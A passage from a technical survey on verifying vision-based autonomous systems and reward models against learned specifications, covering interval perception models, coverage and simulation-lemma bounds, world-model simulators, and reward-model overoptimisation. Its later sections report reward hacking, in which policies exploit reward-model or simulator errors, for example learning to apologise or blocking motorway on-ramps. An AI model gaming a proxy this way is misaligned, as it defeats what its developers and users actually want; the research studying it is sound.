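| Dark, then bright | 0.368 |
| Dark throughout | 0.551 |
| One abstraction from all images | 0.307 |

The pooled abstraction overstates the risk in bright light tenfold and understates it in the dark by almost half. It describes an aircraft for which the light changes at random at each step, which no real aircraft experiences. Separate abstractions solve this problem only for conditions that someone thought to separate. If the bright images include both wet and dry taxiways, the bright-light abstraction still pools the two.

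### Intervals for each distance

*Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) puts the uncertainty about the error rates into the model itself. It studies a car with automatic emergency braking that approaches a stationary obstacle. A detector reports whether each camera image contains the obstacle. The abstraction needs the probability of detection at each distance, and the method computes a range for that probability in three steps.

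The researchers first divide the distances into bins, for example 30 to 40 metres. In each bin they count the readings and detections, and compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for the detection probability. For k detections in n readings and a confidence level of 1 − α, the lower limit is the probability at which the chance of k or more detections is α/2. The upper limit is the probability at which the chance of k or fewer is α/2. The interval contains the true probability at least a fraction 1 − α of the time, which simpler approximations do not guarantee.

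Suppose the detector finds the obstacle in all 100 readings from a bin. A model built on the measured rate would assign zero probability to a miss. But the lower limit p of a 95% interval for the detection rate satisfies p¹⁰⁰ = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 0.964, so the detector may still miss up to 3.6% of the time.

A proof about the whole approach uses every bin, so all the intervals have to be right. With 20 bins at 95% confidence each, at least one would probably be wrong. The method therefore divides the permitted 5% chance of error equally among the bins, so each gets 0.25% and needs a 99.75% interval. The chance that at least one interval is wrong is then at most 20 × 0.25% = 5%, even if errors in different bins are related. In the example, the lower limit now satisfies p¹⁰⁰ = 0.00125 and falls to 0.935. With 1,000 readings, all detections, it would be 0.993.

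These intervals describe the average over a bin, but the car is always at one particular distance, so the last step widens them. The researchers fit a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and lies between 0 and 1, to all the readings together. For each bin, they take the difference δ between the curve's highest and lowest points within the bin, then subtract δ from the interval's lower limit and add it to the upper limit.

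A test with an artificial detector used the true curve p(x) = 1/(1 + exp(0.1(x − 35))) for a distance of x metres. The curve falls from 0.62 at 30 metres to 0.38 at 40 metres, so δ is about 0.245 for this bin. If the readings give an interval of 0.45 to 0.55, it excludes the true values at both ends of the bin. Widening it by δ on each side gives 0.205 to 0.795, which includes them. A bin from 34 to 36 metres needs widening by only 0.05, but it contains fewer readings, so its original interval is wider.

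If the true detection probability varies by no more than δ within the bin, an interval that contains the average will contain every value in the bin once it is widened by δ at each end. This is because the average lies between the lowest and highest values, so no value is more than δ away from it.

The researchers combine these ranges with a model of the car and its brakes to form an interval Markov decision process. Each probability can take any value in its range, and some transitions are nondeterministic because the model divides positions into cells. PRISM then computes the lowest and highest probabilities of avoiding a collision across all these possibilities.

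### The braking study

Cleaveland and colleagues ran a more realistic test in the driving simulator CARLA, using YOLO11, a common object detector, to detect a red Toyota Prius as the obstacle. The controller calculates the time to collision and a warning index based on braking distance. It brakes lightly if one of them falls to its threshold and fully if both do. The car does not brake whenever the detector misses the obstacle.

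The data for the abstraction came from 500 approaches at a constant 6 metres per second, which gave 181,000 readings. The braking system then ran 500 times from a distance of 50 metres and a speed of 20 metres per second. The car crashed in 330 of these runs, or 66%, so the true crash rate probably lies between 62% and 70%. Each method was judged by whether the intervals it computed contained this result.

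| Method | Interval contained the measured result |
|---|---|
| Measured detection rates alone | At no bin width |
| Clopper–Pearson intervals without widening | Only with small bins |
| Confidence intervals of the logistic curve | Not with small bins |
| Clopper–Pearson intervals with widening | At every bin width |

The first method failed even with 181,000 readings, which shows that measured rates can be misleading when a model checker treats them as exact. The full method also succeeded at every bin width with the artificial detector, even when the researchers widened the intervals by only 70% of δ.

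The method succeeded in that it bounded the crash rate correctly, but the car was not safe and crashed in most runs. An interval can also contain the true crash rate just by being very wide, and the researchers acknowledge that theirs are quite conservative for large bins. The evidence covers only one obstacle, one simulator, and one starting distance and speed.

The readings were also collected with the car moving at 6 metres per second, whereas the braking runs started at 20. The abstraction ignores this difference because it assumes that detection depends on distance alone. Each approach produced about 360 readings, and successive images from one approach are nearly alike. The Clopper–Pearson formula treats the readings as independent, so its intervals may be too narrow. The similarity between images can also make the detector miss an obstacle several times in a row, which affects how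 errors build up over a run.

### The assumption about the fitted curve

Cleaveland and colleagues prove that the true probability of safety lies within the computed range with the chosen confidence, such as 95%. The proof assumes that δ, which comes from the logistic curve, is at least as large as the true variation within each bin. The abstraction is a learned model of the vision network, so its guarantee depends on a second learned model, the curve. The 95% does not account for the chance that the curve is wrong.

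A logistic curve over distance either rises throughout or falls throughout, so it cannot represent a local dip. Suppose a detector finds the obstacle 90% of the time in the bin from 30 to 40 metres, except between 33 and 35 metres, where a reflection reduces the rate to 30%. With readings spread evenly over the bin, the average is 78%. If the fitted curve is almost flat there, the final interval might run from 74% to 82%, which contains neither 90% nor 30%. More readings would only narrow the interval around 78%. Smaller bins would reveal the dip if each still had enough readings.

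The braking study gives some reason to expect such errors. The logistic curve's own confidence intervals failed with small bins, which suggests that the real detector does not follow a logistic curve closely. The full method relies less on the curve, using it only to estimate how much detection changes within a bin. The researchers report that the assumption "has been largely upheld" in their studies, and leave investigating it theoretically to future work.

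This assumption is modest and fairly easy to test compared with the assumption that a generator can produce every real image. Engineers can split a bin into narrower ones and check whether the detection rates differ by more than δ. The test is harder when the state has more dimensions, because the number of bins multiplies and each contains fewer readings.

### Conformal bounds on estimates

The braking system needs only a yes or no from its detector, but other networks estimate quantities such as distance. Engineers can bound the error of these estimates by conformal calibration, the method that also sets the threshold of a learned operating domain. Here the threshold is an error size, and the error on a new image from the same source will exceed it with a probability of at most, say, 5%. Engineers don't need to fit a curve to the errors or assume anything else about their distribution.

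A single error bound must cover the states in which the network is least accurate, so it may be too loose to prove anything about other states. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) lets the bound vary with the state and uses it in a reachability analysis, which computes every state the vehicle can reach within a given time. The proof represents the perception network only by this bound. The paper contrasts this with earlier work in which engineers chose the bound by hand, which rules out a formal guarantee. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) applies conformal prediction to shielding, in which a separate component blocks unsafe actions.

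A conformal bound allows a chosen share of errors to exceed it and doesn't limit how large those errors are. In a closed loop, one very large error may cause a crash, so the proof has to account for the chance that the error exceeds the bound at any step. A bound calibrated in bright light may also fail at dusk, as TaxiNet's measured error rates do.

*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) addresses this change of conditions. It builds an interval Markov model of the vision-based system and uses it to verify the system's safety, then checks whether the model fits data from the environment where the system will operate. The guarantee has two levels, a probability of safety and a stated confidence that this probability is high enough. An airport operator could then test the model on images from its own taxiways before relying on error rates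 measured elsewhere.

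## How errors in the specification reach the guarantee

Tests at an airport can show how often a learned specification is wrong there, but engineers still have to work out how much those errors weaken the guarantee. The specification can leave out real inputs or give them the wrong probabilities. Engineers can bound the effect of either error with simple arithmetic, and the bounds often show whether the guarantee is strong enough to use.

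### Inputs outside the modelled set

Suppose a verifier has proved that f is safe on every input in the learned set X̂. The coverage error e is the probability that a real input falls outside X̂. Since f can fail only on inputs outside X̂, the probability that it fails on a real input is at most e. The true probability may be much lower, because f may handle most of the uncovered inputs correctly, but the proof gives no information about them.

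In a closed loop, a run of T steps is safe if X̂ covers all T inputs. If the coverage error is at most e at every step, the probability of failure during the run is at most T × e, because the probability of at least one miss is at most the sum of the probabilities of a miss at each step. This bound holds even if the misses are not independent.

The same bounds hold for a specification network such as the stop-sign detector g, where e is the probability that an image contains a stop sign that g misses.

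Engineers have to estimate e from data. Suppose they collect 10,000 independent real inputs that were not used to build X̂, and X̂ covers all of them. The chance of this result is (1 − e)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which drops to 5% at e ≈ 0.0003, so they can say with 95% confidence that e is at most about 0.0003. A camera that takes ten images a second takes 300 in half a minute, and the bound on the probability of failure in that period is 300 × 0.0003 = 0.09. For an hour of driving, the same calculation gives more than 10, which is useless as a bound.

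A single miss among the 10,000 inputs would raise the half-minute bound to about 0.14. Lowering the bound to 0.001 would take about 900,000 independent inputs without a miss. The true coverage error may be far below these bounds, but engineers cannot show this without more data or further assumptions.

### Real inputs near the modelled ones

A camera image almost never matches a generated one in every pixel, so a generator's coverage error is close to 1 if only exact matches count. Engineers can instead count a real image as covered if it lies within some distance r of an image in X̂. The bound then requires a proof that f is safe on every input within r of X̂, not only on X̂ itself.

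The recall metric of Katz and colleagues uses such distances, but they measured them on training images. With 10,000 new and independent images, engineers could set r to the largest distance they find. The probability that another image lies further away than r is then at most about 0.0003, again with 95% confidence. They can choose r after seeing the images because r would be too small only if all 10,000 lay closer than the distance that 0.03% of images exceed, and the chance of that is 5%.

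The stronger proof is easier if f is not too sensitive. Suppose a steering command must stay below 1, and moving a distance r in image space changes the command by at most L × r. Then it is enough to prove that the command stays below 1 − L × r on X̂. If r = 0.1, the verifier has to prove a limit of 0.8 when L = 2, but a limit of −4 when L = 50, which no sensible controller would satisfy. For many networks, an L that holds everywhere may well be this large.

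### The wrong probabilities

The analyses of TaxiNet and the braking system produce a probability of failure, d, that is correct for the model. To apply it to the real system, engineers need to know how far the model's probabilities are from the real ones. The total variation distance measures this gap as the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Failure is one such event, so the real probability of failure is at most d plus the total variation distance.

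In the following invented example, the model has the right failure rate for each road condition but underestimates how common ice is.

| Road | Probability in the model | Real probability | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0 |
| Wet | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Icy | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

The model's probability of failure is 0.09 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.50 = 0.0059. The total variation distance is the sum of the increases, 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Adding this to the model's probability of failure gives an upper bound of about 0.056 on the real probability, which is 0.026.

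Reweighting gives another bound. If no event is more than w times as likely in reality as in the model, the real probability of failure is at most w × d. Ice is five times as likely in reality as in the model, the highest ratio of any condition, so w = 5 and the bound is about 0.03.

If engineers make f a hundred times more reliable on wet and icy roads, the reweighting bound falls a hundredfold, to 0.0003. The total variation bound falls only to 0.0501, because it includes the total variation distance of 0.05, which stays the same. To guarantee a very low failure rate, engineers therefore need either a tiny total variation distance or a limit on w.

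Reweighting does not work when the model assigns zero probability to an event that can occur. If snow can fall but the model leaves it out, no finite w exists. The remedy is to treat such events as a coverage error. If w bounds the ratio everywhere except on events with total real probability e, the probability of failure is at most w × d + e. The coverage bound is the special case in which the proof makes d zero.

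Both distances are nearly impossible to measure on images. If every simulated image is one shade brighter than the corresponding real one, the two sets of images may not overlap at all. The total variation distance is then 1, even if f produces identical outputs on both. Engineers can avoid this by comparing f's outputs instead of its inputs. Applying f never increases the total variation distance, and the rest of the loop receives only the outputs. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) recommends distances that depend on how far apart two outcomes are, so that a position error of a centimetre counts for less than an error of a metre.

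### Small errors at every step

A closed loop uses its model at every step, so small errors can build up. Suppose that, from every state, the model's probabilities for the next state are within a total variation distance h of the real ones. Imagine a simulated run and a real run that start in the same state. It is possible to pair their random outcomes so that both move to the same next state with a probability of at least 1 − h. They are then still together after T steps with a probability of at least (1 − h)ᵀ. A real failure requires either that the simulated run fails too or that the runs have separated, so

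real probability of failure ≤ d + 1 − (1 − h)ᵀ ≤ d + T × h.

This is a version of the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002 for reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to maximise a score. For h = 0.001 and T = 300 steps, the simple form T × h adds 0.3 to the bound on the failure probability, and the more exact form adds 0.26. For h = 0.01, they add 3 and 0.95, so neither leaves a useful guarantee.

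*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) derives the more exact form by tracking how much the two distributions still overlap after each step. It also proves that no general bound can be smaller. In its example, adapted here to a car, the modeled car always stays in its lane, while the real car leaves it with probability h at each step. The real probability of failure is then exactly 1 − (1 − h)ᵀ.

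The original lemma concerns a score that the system collects at every step, and errors in this score grow faster. After an early mistake, the system loses the points from all later steps, so the possible error grows with the square of the number of steps. If a car can earn one point per step for 300 steps and h is 0.001, the standard bound on the error in its total score is about 45 points. Lobel and Parr's formula gives about 41.

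The factor w grows even faster, because ratios multiply. If some outcome is 1.05 times as likely in reality as in the model at each of 300 steps, w for the whole run can reach 1.05³⁰⁰, or about 2.3 million. Reweighting therefore works best for conditions that stay fixed throughout a run, such as the weather.

These bounds must hold for every controller, so they are often very loose for a particular one. If a detector finds an obstacle 88% of the time and the model assumes 90%, h is 0.02, and over 50 steps the lemma adds 0.64 to the bound on the probability of failure. But the error may hardly affect a car that brakes as soon as it gets a few detections. In the braking study, Cleaveland and colleagues get tighter results by using the model checker to compute the worst case for their own controller.

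### Misses that come together

Many models of perception treat the errors in successive images as independent. Suppose a detector misses an obstacle in 10% of frames, and the car crashes if the detector misses it in five frames in a row. If the misses are independent, the probability of missing it in five given consecutive frames is 0.1⁵, or 0.00001. But if the misses have a lasting cause, such as low sun, they may always occur together. The probability is then 0.1, or 10,000 times as high. If 80% of misses are followed by another miss in the next frame, the probability is 0.1 × 0.8⁴, or about 0.04.

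Clustering can make a crash less likely. If each frame has a 0.1 chance of a miss and a single miss in five frames is enough to cause a crash, the probability of a crash is 1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41 when misses are independent, but only 0.1 when they always occur together. Whether independence is a cautious assumption therefore depends on which patterns of misses cause a crash.

The simulation lemma still holds when misses cluster, but engineers have to measure h correctly. In the example with low sun, the model and the real detector both miss 10% of frames, so comparing their averages shows no error. But after one miss, the real detector is certain to miss the next frame, while the model puts the probability at 10%, so the distance at that step is 0.9. One solution is to include the cause of the misses, such as low sun, in the state.

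Clustering also makes the estimate of the coverage error less certain. If the 10,000 images in the earlier example come from 50 drives, and each drive's images are either all inside X̂ or all outside it, the engineers have only 50 independent samples. Their upper limit on e rises from 0.0003 to about 0.06.

### Controllers that change what the camera sees

An error rate that engineers measure with one controller may be wrong for another, because the two may steer the vehicle into different states.

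Suppose X̂ covers every image taken within a metre of the lane centre but misses 20% of the images taken further out. The old controller spends 0.1% of its time further out, so e is 0.0002. A new controller that cuts corners spends 5% of its time there, which raises e to 0.01. The half-minute bound rises from 0.06 to 3, although the camera, the road and X̂ have not changed.

*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a form of the simulation lemma with a separate term for this effect. The bound is the sum of the model's error on the data used to fit it and the difference between the new controller and the one that collected the data. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives another form, in which the model's error is averaged over the states that the new controller visits inside the model. Engineers can find those states without driving a real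 car, but they need real data from those states to measure the error.

Tests on recorded drives miss this shift because the new controller's actions don't affect the recording. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that errors on recorded data correlate poorly with how well a controller drives in simulation, even more poorly than earlier work suggested. Giving more weight to situations where the network is uncertain raised the correlation by 13% in the CARLA simulator.

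The shift can be worst for controllers trained inside a learned model, because training rewards them for exploiting the model's errors. Dann and colleagues point out that a model can be 99% accurate on average and still be wrong about one transition that a controller learns to use repeatedly. They propose searching for the controller with the largest gap between its simulated and real scores, then collecting more real data where that controller goes. The search can use ordinary reinforcement learning, with the model's error at each step as the reward. In their experiments, this reduced prediction error in the important regions by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2.

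### Learned simulators compared with reality

Since 2025, many researchers have tested how well learned simulators predict real performance. In robotics, a policy is a network that controls a robot, and a world model is a network that predicts the next camera images from earlier images and the robot's actions. The policy responds to the predicted images with an action, which the world model uses to predict the next images. Researchers can then estimate, without using a robot, how often the policy succeeds.

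Early results were encouraging for ranking policies. Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, found that their simulator preserved the order of the policies but had trouble predicting how objects respond to the robot. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, compared simulated results with more than 1,600 real trials of eight policies for a two-armed robot. The simulator ranked the policies accurately on familiar tasks, but its success rates were lower than the real ones. Each run lasted only eight seconds, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere.

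Most of these studies report the Pearson correlation between simulated and real success rates, which is 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line and 0 when there is no linear relationship. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.877. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983 for six policies, each tested in 90 sessions. In that study, however, the world model received a fixed sequence of actions for each session, so the policies could not react to its predicted images. The test therefore did not include the feedback through which errors build up.

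A correlation estimated from only six policies is imprecise. For a measured value of 0.983, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.85 to nearly 1.

Errors can also be large even when the correlation is high. If a simulator adds 20 percentage points to every success rate, its results still correlate perfectly with the real ones. This error does no harm if engineers only want to choose the best policy, but a safety guarantee depends on the actual failure rate.

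Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *WorldFailBench*, ran a more demanding test in which five policies interacted with seven world models on 20 tasks, with a conventional physics simulator as the reference. When they repeated the reference runs, the two sets of success rates had an average correlation of 0.942. The best world model had a correlation of 0.597 with the reference, and the others ranged from −0.31 to 0.26. Part of the gap between these results and the higher figures above may arise because Zhang and colleagues compared policies within each task, whereas averaging over many tasks lets errors cancel.

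They also found that the world models misjudged how often the policies had planning and execution failures by an average of 16 to 34 percentage points, compared with 6 points between repeated reference runs. Total variation distance is at least as large as the error for any single event, so its average must also be at least roughly this large, apart from sampling noise. A guarantee that adds this distance to the simulated failure rate could not show that a robot fails less than about 10% of the time.

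The world models were particularly poor at predicting where a policy stops working. Zhang and colleagues chose 60 pairs of similar scenes with sharply different reference success rates. In 95% of the comparisons, the models predicted too small a change. In one case, turning a bottle by a further 20 degrees reduced a policy's success rate from 100% to 0%. Four models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of only 20 percentage points.

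### Simulators that miss failures

Many of these errors make policies look better than they are. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) found that both world models it tested made tasks easier than they were for the real robot. In *DreamTrue* (2026), the baseline simulators often showed a robot completing a task after a grasp that had actually failed. Additional training reduced the average error in success rates, measured against a conventional simulator, from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. But Choromanski and colleagues found the opposite bias, so engineers cannot correct for bias without real tests.

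Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, changed the actions in successful robot runs and executed the altered runs to see which failed. A world model with standard training scored 80% of 484 such failures as successes. This is the worst kind of error for the reweighting bound, because w becomes very large when a simulator assigns almost no probability to common failures.

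Xu and colleagues then trained the model on other failures of this kind. Four retrained versions scored 30% to 43% of the test failures as successes. In the version they examined most closely, the share of real successes scored as failures rose from 31% to 38%, so part of the apparent improvement came from a greater tendency to score any outcome as a failure. That version had also become better at distinguishing successes from failures. On another set of tasks, the model scored only 2.5% of failures as successes but 99% of successes as failures, so a low rate of missed failures does not show that a simulator is accurate.

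The length of a run also matters, as the simulation lemma predicts. In *GigaWorld-1*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed 324,000 simulated segments, joined into runs of about 20 to 30, and found that a simulator's value for evaluation depends mainly on whether it keeps following the robot's actions over a long run, and much less on how realistic its images look over a short one. A high video-quality score, such as the one *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports for driving scenes, therefore does not show that a model predicts failures well. Saving compute can also change the result. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), some world models ranked two policies in the wrong order when they generated each prediction in only two sampling steps.

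*Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that visits new states or exploits a flaw in the simulator. The shift is the same as in the lane example, with the simulator in place of X̂.

Car companies want learned simulators mainly for rare events, where the simulators' accuracy is hardest to check. Waymo (2026) uses its world model to test its driving system in situations that its cars seldom or never meet on the road. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, Wayve reports that tests in its GAIA-3 model closely mirror real driving. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) compares a learned driving simulator with one that reconstructs recorded scenes. This comparison can expose differences between the two simulators but not errors they share. To show with 95% confidence that a failure rate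 is below 1 in 10,000, engineers would need about 30,000 independent real runs without a failure. Few robot studies have more than a few hundred real runs per policy.

Learned simulators are more reliable for finding faults than for guaranteeing safety, because engineers can check each fault on a real robot. Choromanski and colleagues searched their simulator for unsafe behaviour and found that a policy touched a person's hand while reaching for a block, and closed a laptop that had scissors lying on it. They recreated both scenes with real props, and the robot made the same mistakes.

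## Reward models under optimisation

Engineers can check a simulated failure on a real robot, but developers of language models have no such test for much of what they want. People have to judge whether an answer is helpful, and they cannot read the millions of answers that a model produces during training. Developers therefore fit a reward model to a sample of human judgements and rely on its scores for the rest. The reward model is a learned specification that developers use both to train the network and to check it.

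### From comparisons to scores

The training data usually consist of comparisons, each with a prompt x, an answer y⁺ that someone preferred and an answer y⁻ that they rejected. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, describe the standard method, which rests on the Bradley–Terry model of choice. The reward model r gives each answer a score, and the difference between two scores determines the probability that a person prefers one answer to the other:

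P(y₂ preferred to y₁) = σ(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 0.5 probability of being preferred, and an answer that leads by one point has a probability of 0.73. Training minimises the average of −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)). This loss is 0.31 when the preferred answer leads by one point and 1.31 when it trails by one. Adding the same number to all scores for a prompt does not change the loss, so no particular score means "good enough".

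Developers use the scores in two main ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the user receives the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself, which researchers then call the policy, so that it produces high-scoring answers more often. The usual objective is

average score − λ × KL(π‖π₀),

where π is the policy and π₀ is the model before this training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved. To compute it, take the logarithm of how many times likelier each answer has become, and average over the policy's answers. The number λ sets the price of moving away.

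### The correspondence with verification

The parts of this process match those of verification against a learned specification.

| Verification | Reward learning |
|---|---|
| Network under verification, f | Policy |
| Learned specification | Reward model |
| Proof that f meets the specification | High average score |
| Real fault that the specification misses | Bad answer with a high score |

In both columns, success is judged against a model that may be wrong. But a proof covers every input in the modelled set, while an average score describes only the sampled answers, so a policy with an excellent average can still give a terrible answer to one prompt in ten thousand.

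Verification and reinforcement learning also use the learned model's errors in opposite ways. A verifier looks for disagreements between f and the stop-sign detector g so that an engineer can inspect them. Reinforcement learning searches for answers with high scores and makes them more frequent, whether they are good or the reward model overrates them. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. An engineer could have noticed this error as a false alarm in a verification query, but in training the policy learns to apologise more often.

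A policy also writes the answers that the reward model scores, whereas f has no influence on its inputs when it classifies single images. Each training step can therefore move the answers further from the data used to fit the reward model. The closest case in verification is a new controller that steers the car into states where the learned specification is poor.

### Retraining a network until it passes

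Verification can become much like reward learning. When a proof fails, engineers naturally add the counterexamples to the training data, retrain the network f and verify it again, perhaps many times. This makes the learned specification a training target. Suppose the specification contains a collapsed generator that never draws the dashes of the centreline. Each round corrects f on images without dashes, but f could get worse on images with dashes and the loop would not detect it.

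The coverage bound still holds for a network that passes after retraining, provided that f does not affect which inputs occur. But after retraining, we have less reason to hope that the true failure rate is far below the bound.

Suppose engineers train 1,000 candidate networks, of which 10 are safe. Verification against the learned specification passes all the safe networks and rejects 98% of the unsafe ones. About 20 unsafe networks then pass alongside the 10 safe ones, so two thirds of the networks that pass are unsafe. If 900 of the 1,000 had been safe, only 2 of the 902 that passed would be unsafe, even with the same specification and verifier. A successful proof is weaker evidence of safety after many failed attempts, and engineers who retrain against a learned specification need fresh data from outside that loop.

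### How far selection can amplify a flaw

Best-of-n sampling is simple enough to allow an exact bound. Let p be the probability that the language model writes an answer with some flaw. The selected answer can have the flaw only if at least one of the n answers has it, so

P(selected answer has the flaw) ≤ 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ n × p.

If 0.1% of answers have a given flaw, the limit is 9.5% at n = 100 and 63% at n = 1,000. The same argument applies to any outcome, so the reweighting factor w from the earlier bounds is at most n.

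Whether best-of-n selects flawed answers as often as the limit above allows depends on how those answers score. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that best-of-n selects an answer y with probability F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ, where F(y) is the probability that a random answer scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is the probability that it scores strictly lower. If the flawed answers fill the top 0.1% of scores, the probability of selecting one is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is the limit. If they score around the middle, best-of-n almost never selects one at n = 100.

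The bound does not depend on the reward model, so a developer can use it without trusting the scores. If at most 0.001% of the original model's answers have a flaw, then less than 0.1% of answers chosen by best-of-100 will have it. Showing with 95% confidence that the original model's rate is this low would take about 300,000 independent answers without the flaw.

Reinforcement learning has no comparable limit on how much more likely an answer can become. The policy that maximises the usual objective multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(r/λ), where r is the reward model's score and λ is the weight of the KL penalty, and rescales the results to add up to 1. With λ = 0.1, overrating an answer by one point multiplies its probability relative to an equally good, correctly scored answer by about 22,000. The KL penalty limits the average change across answers, so a single answer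 can still become much more likely. Raising one answer's probability from one in a million to one in ten requires a KL divergence of about 1.06. Best-of-7 can have a slightly larger KL divergence, yet it makes no answer more than seven times as likely.

Training may not reach this optimum, because a policy has to produce an answer before training can reinforce it. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove for a simplified policy that errors on sufficiently rare answers hardly affect the result. But the rarity threshold in their theorem shrinks exponentially as training gets longer.

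### Overoptimisation in experiments

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how real quality changes as optimisation against a reward model continues. Human labels were too expensive, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced human labellers. The researchers used 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised language models against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

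The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, reached a peak and fell. With d = √KL, the gain in gold score closely followed

d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constant α describes the early gain, and β describes the rate at which errors reduce it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). If α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain peaks at 1.0 when n is about 150 and falls to 0.66 at n = 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results of a run up to n = 60,000.

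Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they tolerated more optimisation. Training proxies on more comparisons also helped, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 hardly did better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training but reached its peak at almost the same KL divergence. The KL penalty acted only like early stopping, since it did not raise the gold score at any given divergence. Gao and colleagues caution that this last result may depend on their training settings.

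Leaving out the separate reward model does not avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train the policy directly on the comparisons.

These experiments left open how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit for a simplified model in which the true quality of answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the gain is at most

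σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2qM)}),

where q is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, more optimisation cannot raise the limit, and it may do harm. More data raises the limit very slowly. Even if every answer were relevant to every prompt (q = 1), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only 37%.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The best gain each proxy could support grew roughly in line with √log M, which explained 95% to 99% of the variation. M and √M fitted far worse. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted about as well as √log M, so the experiment is stronger evidence for slow growth than for the exact formula. They have not yet tested the law with human preferences or with a policy they train.

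### Small errors and large regret

Developers usually judge a reward model by its errors on answers from the original model, but small errors there do not ensure small regret, which is what developers care about. Regret is how far the true quality of the final answers falls short of what a good policy would achieve.

Suppose the original model writes a certain worthless answer once in 10,000 attempts, and the reward model scores that answer 1 when its true value is 0. If all other scores are right, the mean squared error on the original model's answers is only 0.0001. But a policy that maximises the score can end up writing the worthless answer every time, which raises the error to 1.

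The general relation follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Let ε² be the mean squared error on the original model's answers. Let C be the average, over the new policy's answers, of how many times likelier each has become. Then

average error on the new policy's answers ≤ √(C × ε²).

In the example, C = 10,000 and the bound is exactly 1. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block et al., 2025) proves that no algorithm can avoid the problem entirely. For any method of choosing answers, there are cases where it falls short of a good policy by at least a quarter of √(C × ε²), where C now describes the good policy. Developers can therefore expect to learn only a limited amount about answers the original model rarely writes.

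A limit on the worst error would be much more useful. If every score were within 0.1 of the truth, the answer with the highest score would be at most 0.2 worse than the best one available. Such a limit is analogous to an over-approximation because it covers every answer. The Bradley–Terry loss provides no such limit. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, point out that comparisons record which answer people prefer but not by how much, so score errors can be arbitrarily large even when the loss is as low as possible. They also show that the effect of an error on the trained policy depends on e^(error/λ), which is why weak penalties (small λ) are risky.

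Accuracy on held-out comparisons is also a poor guide because, as Shang and colleagues show, some errors are harmless and others even helpful. Training can stall on mediocre answers that the policy already writes often, and a reward model that underrates those answers pushes the policy past them. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that equally accurate reward models can lead to very different rates of improvement. Shang and colleagues developed accuracy measures that give harmful errors more weight. These usually predicted the results of training better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

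### Proxies that stop correlating

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a usable proxy as one that correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true reward than the base policy. In one of the paper's simulations, self-driving cars mix with human drivers, and the true goal is to shorten everyone's journeys. Average speed is a sensible proxy for this in ordinary traffic, but cars trained to maximise it blocked a motorway's on-ramps. Traffic on the motorway then moved freely while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely.

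Their main theorem gives a lower limit on the true gain. If r is the correlation, and both gains are in standard deviations under the base policy, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)).

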